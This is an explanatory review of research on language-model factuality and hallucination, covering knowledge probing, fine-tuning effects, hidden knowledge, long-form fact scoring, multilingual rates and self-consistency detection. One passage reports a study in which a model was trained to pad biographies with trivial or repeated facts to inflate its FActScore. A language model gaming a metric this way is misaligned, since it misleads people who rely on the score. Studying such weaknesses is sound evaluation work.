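# Factuality, hallucination and honesty of language models in EMNLP research

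## What it means for a language model to know a fact

Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) is a yearly research conference on how computers process human language. Since 2020, a companion volume, Findings, has published papers that reviewers judged sound but that were not accepted to the main programme. The call for the Budapest meeting, *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (Arase, 2026), invited negative findings and failed reproductions as well as new results. Research on what language models know has advanced in much the same way, with papers correcting earlier ones.

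A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, appends it and repeats. Always picking the most likely token ("greedy decoding") gives one fixed answer to a prompt. Picking with some randomness gives sampled responses, which can differ for the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Some older models, such as Google's BERT (2018), instead fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. Both kinds of model acquire facts through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit a large body of text. A model's stored knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights, without looking anything up.

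People often ask for models that are truthful and honest, and the two can come apart. A truthful speaker avoids false statements. An honest speaker does not assert what they believe to be false, and does not misstate how confident they are. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| The speaker believes | The speaker answers | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
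| Canberra | Sydney | no | no: an ordinary lie |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes: an honest mistake |
| Sydney | Canberra | yes | no: a lie that happens to be true |

We can fill in the "truthful" column by checking the statements against an atlas. For the "honest" column, we also need to know what the speaker believes, and there is no agreed way to establish that for a language model. The closest thing researchers can measure is the model's stored knowledge.

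### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., EMNLP 2019) proposed a definition simple enough for a computer to test. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A model knows the fact if it correctly fills the blank in a cloze statement that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___". The knowledge bases in the title are databases of such triples, which engineers often fill by running extraction software over text.

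The test, called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), draws on four collections. Google-RE supplies 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. T-REx supplies 34,039 facts in 41 relations from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. ConceptNet adds 11,458 commonsense facts, such as that ravens can fly. SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, adds 305 questions, which Petroni and colleagues rewrote by hand as cloze statements. ConceptNet came with ready-made sentences, but for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx they wrote one template with slots for the subject and the object.

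Petroni and colleagues kept only facts whose object is a single token, because generating longer answers involves extra settings that would make the results harder to interpret. A larger vocabulary makes it harder to rank the right token first, so every model ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the tested vocabularies share. They scored the models by precision at one, which gives a fact 1 if the right token ranks first and 0 otherwise, and averaged these scores within each relation and then across relations.

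Precision at one checks only whether a model's top-ranked word is correct, so a near-miss made with little confidence scores the same as a confident error. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", BERT-large, the 340-million-parameter version of BERT, ranked "Hess" first, followed by "Hermann", "Schmidt", "Hamburg" and "Ludwig". This scores zero, although the correct answer, which appears in the prompt, ranked fourth out of 21,000 words. The top candidates also had similarly low probabilities. The log probabilities were −7.0 for "Hess" and −7.5 for "Hamburg", or less than 0.1% each if the logarithms are natural. By contrast, BERT-large gave "Paris" a probability of about 60% for "Adolphe Adam died in ___".

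On T-REx, BERT-large scored 32.3%. Petroni and colleagues compared it with a relation extractor, a program trained to pull triples out of sentences, and gave the extractor generous help. It received sentences known to state the test facts, and an "oracle" matched up the names: if the program found any triple of the right relation in a sentence, it got credit for the right subject and object. It scored 33.8%. A baseline that always guesses the commonest object for each relation scored 22.0%. The averages hide a good deal:

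| T-REx relations | Facts | Commonest object | Extractor with oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (e.g. capital of) | 937 | 1.8% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.3% |
| All | 34,039 | 22.0% | 33.8% | 32.3% |

The high score of 74.5% comes from only two relations. On many-to-many relations, which make up over a third of the facts, BERT-large scored about two points higher than guessing the same answer every time.

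On the SQuAD items, Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large, which answered without retrieving any text, with DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the articles it retrieves. DrQA got 37.5% right and BERT-large 17.4%. When the right answer only had to appear among the top ten, the gap was smaller, with DrQA at 63.5% and BERT-large at 57.1%. They concluded that language models trained on ever more text might become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

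### A lower bound, or good guessing

Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different wording might succeed where their template failed. Later work supported this. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% with better prompts. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, kept the templates but put ten other facts of the same relation before each question, which raised BERT-large's score on T-REx from 32.5% to 44.8%. The template caused some of the original failures. BERT-large completed "Rodmarton is a ___" with "farmer" instead of the expected "village". After one example sentence about an airport, its top two answers were "town" and "village".

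Correct answers give a lower bound on what a model knows only if they reflect knowledge. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze argued in *E-BERT* (2019; Findings of EMNLP 2020) that many do not. BERT correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. If BERT relies on how the name sounds, its answer about Marais is only a good guess.

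To measure the effect, they deleted guessable questions from Google-RE and T-REx with two filters. The first removes any question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Apple" in "Apple Watch" or "Hamburg" in "Hamburg Airport". It removed 12% of all questions and 75% of the "named after" questions. The second queries BERT about each part of a person's name ("Jean is a common name in the following language: ___") and removes the original question if the right answer is among the top three. BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first filter and to 23.0% after both. The score of BERT-base, the smaller version, fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

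The questions that the filters removed were easy mainly for a model that could read the subject's name, rather than for any model. Poerner and colleagues tested this with a variant of BERT in which they replaced the name with a vector, a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia's text and links, so that there was no spelling to exploit. That variant's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after filtering. Still, BERT's filtered score of 23.0% is not a corrected measure of its knowledge, because the filters also delete facts that a model might both know and be able to guess.

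*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, EMNLP 2020) raises the opposite problem, a prompt that does too much. It replaces the hand-written template with one found by computer search, made up of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. The search starts from placeholder tokens and uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements that should make the right answers more probable. Gradients estimate how a change in the input would alter the output. The search then tries the shortlisted tokens, keeps the best and repeats. For each relation, it learns from up to 1,000 known facts, none of them in the test set. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish. The one for an athlete's playing position reads "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". With seven trigger tokens, BERT-base's score on T-REx rose from 31.1% to 43.3%, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains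 more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated.

Some of that gain may come from the search. Shin and colleagues note that when a few answers dominate the training facts, the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely. On the relation between musicians and their genres, the score jumped from 0.75% to 55.4%, which looks more like the effect of a prompt that favors popular genres than the recall of a thousand separate facts. Seven tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 carry at most roughly 104 bits. That is far too little to store a thousand answers, and the test facts were not used in the search anyway, so the search did not teach BERT which genre a particular musician plays. But 104 bits are enough to convey which few answers are usually right, and this can raise the score on LAMA, where guessing the same answer every time already gets 22%.

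A LAMA score can be too low because of clumsy prompt wording and too high because of guessing, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which error dominates. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) lists prompt bias, co-occurrence statistics and dataset quirks among the shortcuts that later critics identified. It also cites evidence that recall, shortcuts and guesswork activate different mechanisms in a model.

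### Degrees of knowing, and what new facts do

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (EMNLP 2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues graded knowledge by how often a model answers correctly, whereas a single fill-in-the-blank test gives only a yes or a no. They gave Google's PaLM 2-S each question in ten versions, each preceded by four randomly chosen worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per version, 170 in all. A fact is HighlyKnown if all ten greedy answers are right (24% of their data), MaybeKnown if only some are (23%), WeaklyKnown if every greedy answer is wrong but at least one sampled answer is right (17%), and Unknown if all 170 answers are wrong (36%).

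Gekhman and colleagues wanted the grades to test a common conjecture about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The conjecture is that when fine-tuning examples contain facts the model does not know, the model learns to produce answers without any basis in its stored knowledge. It would then hallucinate, which means producing fluent statements that are presented as fact but are false or unsupported. To test this, the researchers fixed the size of the training set, varied the share of Unknown facts in it, and used accuracy on separate test questions as their proxy for hallucination.

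The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had hardly absorbed them. After 50 passes it had absorbed them all. A model trained only on Unknown facts then fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the test, and on HighlyKnown facts, which it had answered almost perfectly, from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all their runs a straight line fitted well:

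accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training examples that are Known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are Unknown and learned)

Training on unfamiliar facts also damaged answers about relations absent from the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are located can make a model worse at answering who founded a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews one possible mechanism, in which the tokens of a newly learned answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

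Gekhman and colleagues also tried training the model to admit ignorance. In a half-Known, half-Unknown training set, they changed the answer to every Unknown question to "I don't know". With early stopping, the relabelled model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, against 43.0% for the ordinary model. After long training, its accuracy was still 61.8%, while the ordinary model's fell to 38.8%. These figures overstate the benefit a little, because the relabelled model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point. Counted over all questions, it got about 36% right and 22% wrong, while the ordinary model got 43% right and 57% wrong. Giving up seven correct answers per hundred to avoid 35 false ones is worthwhile for most purposes. All of these results come from one model and short answers, and Gekhman and colleagues leave longer texts to future work.

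### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

"Unknown" in that scheme means that 170 attempts failed. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) later asked whether a model can know an answer that it does not produce. For a given question, they paired each correct answer in a set of plausible answers with each incorrect one, and defined knowledge, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

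The scores can be external or internal. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either of generating the answer or of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can use the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from those states whether an answer is correct. If the probe yields a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

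One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Google's Gemma-2-9B ranked "BMW" far ahead by generation probability and got three pairs right. It got five right by the probability of "True" and all eight by the probe.

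The full study covered three open models of seven to nine billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the true answer if it was missing. The probe did better in every comparison, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 tries. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% with the true answer added to the samples.

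A probe learns from labelled examples, so, as with AutoPrompt, the knowledge may be in the classifier rather than the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the test facts out of the probe's training and making the probe rank rival answers to the same question, which it could not do just by detecting which questions are hard. There is still reason for caution, because Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and that some false answers produce internal states much like those of true ones.

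Others doubt that such knowledge is hidden at all. In the yes/no task of *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model answered "yes" every time and so scored exactly 50%. Yet it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. The information was present in the output probabilities and was lost only when they were converted into an answer. This objection does not apply straightforwardly to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and shifting them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among its high-probability candidates, as "Hamburg" was in 2019.

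A model's wrong answer is not a lie just because the model has hidden knowledge of the right one. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue who blurts out the wrong one has the right name stored somewhere but is not lying. Similarly, a high probe score shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model's output contradicts anything one could call a belief.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), published at ICML rather than EMNLP, is the largest study of the question so far and uses no probes. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to the missing words, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. A fact counts as known if the model usually answers four questions correctly without the passage, two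 in each direction (such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tests, but as known only if it succeeds on all four of four. The definitions less easily explain other comparisons in the study. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited, but of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Nearly all the models also did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text, but not when those questions were multiple-choice.

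Letting the models write out intermediate reasoning before answering cut the failures to 11–12%, even though recalling these facts requires no reasoning. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) attributes the effect to the extra tokens, which give the model room for more computation, and to the related facts it writes down, which make the right answer easier to retrieve.

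## Factual precision: scoring long answers one fact at a time

The tests described so far call for short answers, which a grader can mark right or wrong. A single mark works badly for a longer text, such as a biography, because a chatbot will usually get some things right and others wrong, often within one sentence. If one error makes the whole answer wrong, a biography with two thirds of its statements correct scores zero, the same as one with a tenth correct.

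Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, an EMNLP paper, proposed scoring each piece of information separately. They split a response into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A sentence about "a retired American astronaut and test pilot", for instance, yields four: the man is retired, is American, was an astronaut and was a test pilot. The response's factual precision is the share of these facts that a chosen knowledge source supports:

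f(y) = (atomic facts in response y that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Prompts on which it abstains drop out of the average.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting all three assumptions.

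A FActScore therefore measures agreement with a particular source, which is different from truth. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, because Fischer patented a metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier. Two human checkers disagreed about whether "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" counted as supported. (SelfCheckGPT, from the same conference, does without a source altogether.)

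### The human study

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages: OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. InstructGPT first split the texts into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the splits. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled each fact Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography.

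| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

These scores are for systems from early 2023 and don't show how current models perform. All three systems did worse on rarer people, with ChatGPT's score falling from 80% for the people mentioned most often to 16% for those mentioned least. Precision also fell towards the end of each text. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training text, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones.

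PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% looks low for a system that could have copied from Wikipedia. It is low partly because facts labelled "Irrelevant" count against a system. These made up 14.8% of PerplexityAI's results, often because it had copied search results about something else, and excluding them would raise its score to roughly 85%. The "Not-supported" label also covers several kinds of problem. In a sample of 30 such facts from PerplexityAI, 13 were contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven, such as a claim that someone had donated to charity, failed mainly because Wikipedia did not mention them. Five were subjective, three were labelling errors, one was irrelevant, and one reflected an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

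### What "less than 2% error" means

To avoid paying people, Min and colleagues automated the procedure. InstructGPT splits the text into individual facts. For each fact, a search program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model reads them and judges the fact true or false. An optional check hides each token of the fact in turn and uses a second model to estimate how likely that token is, given a body of reference text. If this check is used, a fact counts as true only if both methods accept it.

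In one example, a version of Meta's LLaMA judged the false statement "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" to be supported, even with retrieved passages to consult. It apparently guessed from the name, much as BERT did with people's native languages. The extra check rejected the statement, using a passage that describes Oboh as a Canadian architect.

The paper's abstract gives the error of the automatic version as less than 2%. That figure is the gap between the automatic average and the human average, and it depends on choosing the right judge for each system:

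| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA with retrieval and extra check | 1.4 points off | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 5.1 points off | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Neither judge stays within two points on all three systems, and anyone scoring a new model without human labels cannot know which judge to trust. Min and colleagues recommend running both.

A judge can get the average score exactly right while getting many individual verdicts wrong. If it accepts ten unsupported facts out of a hundred and rejects ten supported ones, the errors cancel in the average, but a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues also measured how well the judges identified unsupported facts, using F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that were unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the judge flagged. ChatGPT scored 87.5, 80.2 and 65.8 on the three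 systems, and LLaMA with the extra check scored 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3. ChatGPT gave better verdicts on all three systems but worse averages on two of them, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so they didn't cancel out. A developer comparing models may care mostly about the average, but a reader who wants to know which sentence to distrust needs accurate individual verdicts.

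Average scores from different judges are not interchangeable. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the procedure with freely downloadable models, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to judge the facts. Across ten older models, its scores correlated above 0.99 with the originals, but their levels differed a great deal. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% with ChatGPT as judge, 59.9% with LLaMA and the extra check, and 50.1% with the open models. A FActScore is therefore useful for ranking models scored by the same judge, but much less useful as an absolute measure of a model's accuracy.

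### Missing from the source, or missing from the answer

Some true facts count as unsupported because they are not in Wikipedia. For example, ChatGPT correctly stated that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. When Min and colleagues checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about rarer people against the whole web, they found support for three. Correcting for errors at that rate would raise ChatGPT's score on the rarest people from 16% to about 24% at most. Even at three times that rate, the score would be only about 41%, so gaps in Wikipedia do not explain the fall from 80%.

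A more basic limitation is that precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. One generated biography of Mary I of England has high precision because it correctly reports that she was queen, that her father annulled his marriage to her mother, and that she lost her place in the line of succession. But it ends there, without explaining how she regained that place and came to the throne.

A model can also raise its score by answering only easy prompts or by saying little. The seven-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna wrote 46. That is roughly seven supported and ten unsupported facts per biography for Alpaca, and 18 supported and 28 unsupported for Vicuna. Which biographies are better depends on how much harm an error does, which FActScore does not measure. Min and colleagues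 recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

### Rewarding coverage

Wei and colleagues (2024) responded with a score called F1@K, which also rewards coverage. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, a Findings of EMNLP paper, adopted it for their own test. Let S be the number of supported facts in an answer, N the total number of facts, and K the number of supported facts that a complete answer should contain. Then:

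- precision P = S ÷ N
- recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

With K = 20:

| Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 20 | 29% | 40% | 0.33 |

The second answer now scores higher than the first, as most readers would want. The last row is harder to defend, because an answer with 20 unsupported statements ties with one that has none. Until an answer reaches K supported facts, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (N + K), so adding a statement raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model that has given four correct facts and no wrong ones would therefore raise its expected score by adding a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right. Plain precision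 has the opposite fault of encouraging short answers, because it discourages any statement less reliable than the answer's current average. Neither incentive is quite right for a model that is meant to be honest about what it knows.

Scores also depend on the choice of K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that on LongFact, the set of prompts that Wei and colleagues built, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, so a model's score depends partly on how much the other models write. A version of GPT-3.5 that wrote about nine sentences per answer averaged 43.5, while an earlier version that wrote about 16 averaged 56.0. Song and colleagues note that it is debatable whether longer answers are always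 better.

### Padding, and claims that cannot be checked

When a metric counts facts, a model can raise its score by padding its answer with trivial or repeated ones. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small Mistral model to write biographies full of trivial statements, such as that a footballer "is part of a football squad". Its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. Training it to repeat easy facts in different words gave a score of 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with trivial statements. F1@K would not obviously help with repetition, since twenty paraphrases of one true fact could count as twenty supported facts.

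Their remedy is to filter the facts after splitting the answer and before checking them. The filter drops any fact that another selected fact already implies, and gives more weight to facts that would be hard to predict from platitudes such as "this person exists". With the filter, scores fell to 36.2% for the trivial biographies and 21.9% for the repetitive ones, but only from 54.0% to 49.6% for ordinary biographies.

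Outside biographies, many sentences cannot be checked. Song and colleagues cite a text that compares a plant pigment to a superhero cape. FActScore and SAFE, the web-searching checker of Wei and colleagues, would extract this comparison as a claim and might penalize the model for it. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims about events or states, uses the surrounding sentences to resolve pronouns, and searches Google for evidence. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

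The claims were still hard to check. When people compared 320 of them with the search results, they judged 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, like the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, for which Song and colleagues found no evidence either way. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so a low score can mean that a model makes things up or that its claims can't be settled by a few search snippets.

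VeriScore is still in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) takes it as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

### When the facts are right and the story is wrong

Checking facts one by one misses errors in how they relate to each other. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test of this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, an EMNLP paper. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events and had a language model write them as a story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the new story starts with Amy going out with John, that seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

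Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scores an accurate summary above a shuffled one, where chance is 50%. FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, did so 50.45% of the time. The same model reached only 64.23% when it judged each text as a whole. Their method, which checks the order of events as well as the facts, improved on earlier fact-by-fact methods by over 8%. The result matters for honesty because people often deceive with statements that are individually true.

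Splitting an answer into facts can also damage those facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *VeriFact* (EMNLP 2025), repair incomplete or missing facts before checking them. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, avoid splitting where they can. Their program maps which people, places and things a sentence connects, and checks the sentence whole if the map is simple. If the map has separate parts or a long chain of connections, the program checks each connection individually, using the full sentence as context. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rejects the flat list of facts because it cannot represent how an answer should order or group its content. It also observes that most work on long answers still measures precision, and much less measures coverage.

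### Rates across languages

Most of this research uses English. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (EMNLP 2025), Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš estimated hallucination rates for 11 small open models in 30 languages. They generated about 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles in those languages and trained a detector to mark the hallucinated tokens in the answers. They counted tokens rather than facts, and their definition of hallucination is broader than usual because it includes subjective statements.

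Because the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its counts. If it flags H of N tokens, a share P of its flags are right, and it catches a share R of all hallucinated tokens, then:

estimated rate = (P × H) ÷ (R × N)

Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. About 60 of the flags are correct. Those are three quarters of the tokens it should have flagged, so the true total is about 80 tokens, or 8%.

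The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12%, and smaller models hallucinated more. By language, rates ranged from 5.83% in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.81% in Hebrew. The rate did not correlate with how much text exists in a language. Models wrote longer answers in better-resourced languages, so they produced more hallucinated tokens there in total, but not a higher share.

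The correction depends on accurate values of P and R, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured on texts in which GPT-4 had deliberately planted errors. P, the share of flags that are correct, normally depends on how common errors are, so a value measured on texts full of planted errors may be too high for ordinary answers. They had human labels for only five languages, where rates based on those labels correlated well (0.83) with rates based on GPT-4's own labels. This is reassuring about the choice of labels, but it doesn't show whether planting the errors distorted the estimates.

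By contrast, an earlier study, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), applied FActScore to biographies in 19 languages and found that hallucination rates differed, especially between languages with much and little available text. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different tasks, models and units. A model might well answer questions about a Sindhi article tolerably and still write poor biographies in Sindhi. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) tries to make such comparisons easier by drawing on one question-answering dataset for every language. It provides synthetic hallucinations in 215 languages, but has so far evaluated models only in English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

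## Detecting hallucinations without a reference text

Some papers published at EMNLP cite works that do not exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the EMNLP, ACL and NAACL conferences and found at least one invented reference in 295 of them. Twenty of these papers date from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 published 154 of them, which is 3.7% of its papers. One invented reference carries the note "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", and another links to a real paper with a different title and authors.

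Language models are a likely source of invented references, but Sakai and colleagues warn that such a reference does not prove that a model wrote it. An author may have copied the entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager that already contained the mistake. The number of affected papers is probably higher than 295, because the team looked mainly at references that mention arXiv or one of the ACL conferences, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

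To find the invented references, a program extracted about 740,000 citations and searched databases of published papers for matching titles. It flagged 2,950 papers, which Sakai and colleagues checked by hand. Only a tenth of them contained an invented reference. Many of the false alarms came from errors in reading the PDFs.

Citations should be among the easiest claims to check, since databases list most papers in the field. Most other claims have no such list, and FActScore also needs a knowledge source. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of hallucination in the model itself, either in how its answers vary or in its internal states.

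### Comparing a model's answers with each other

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model's sampled answers will agree on facts it has learned and differ when it is hallucinating. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training text mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the sampled answers will disagree. Token probabilities can show this directly, but services such as ChatGPT did not provide them at the time. SelfCheckGPT needs only the text of the answers.

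In the most accurate version, the model first writes its main answer, and then 20 more responses to the same prompt with the temperature set to 1. For every sentence in the main answer, a language model reads each of the 20 samples and judges whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) ÷ 20

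Suppose the judge answers "No" for 15 samples, "Yes" for four, and unclearly for one. The score is (15 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.775, which suggests a hallucination. The passages in the paper's test average eight sentences, so checking one passage takes about 160 judgments.

A cheaper version replaces the judge with a small classifier trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It uses only the classifier's raw scores for entailment (e) and contradiction (c):

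probability of contradiction = exp(c) ÷ (exp(e) + exp(c))

The sentence's score is again the average over the samples. Three other versions measure how similar the sentences are, whether the samples give the same answers to quiz questions about the passage, and how rarely a sentence's words occur in the samples.

To test hallucination detection without a reference text, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. They judged 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely invented, so 73% counted as non-factual.

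They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. A detector gives every sentence a suspicion score, and the user flags all sentences above some cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are non-factual, and recall is the share of non-factual sentences that get flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the curve summarizes this trade-off, with 100 as a perfect score. Because 73% of the sentences are non-factual, a detector that guesses at random has a precision of about 73% at any cut-off, so its score is 73.0 rather than 50.

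| Method | Finding any non-factual sentence | Harder task | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| Best measure from GPT-3's token probabilities | 87.5 | 38.9 | 57.8 |
| Contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| Language model as judge | 93.4 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| Same judge, with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6 | 65.3 | 85.9 |

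The harder task was to find entirely invented sentences in passages that were only partly invented. This is closer to what a reader needs, since an entirely wrong passage is easier to catch. SelfCheckGPT still did much better than chance, but using a reference paragraph added another 12 points, so comparing samples is a weaker substitute for a reference text when errors are mixed with facts.

ChatGPT was the judge in these results, so GPT-3 was not strictly checking itself. With four samples, the correlation with human scores was 73.1 when GPT-3 judged its own text and 76.5 when ChatGPT judged it. Less capable models could not judge the text.

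The high share of false sentences also inflates the detectors' scores. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false sentences and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If 73% of sentences are false, as in this test, about 92% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are false, about 19% of the same detector's flags are correct. A score of 93.4 on GPT-3's biographies is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a user of a more accurate model would see.

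### When agreement misleads

A model can make the same mistake every time. If it has learned a common misconception, or has confused two people with the same name, all 20 samples may support the false sentence, which then scores zero, and drawing more samples would not help.

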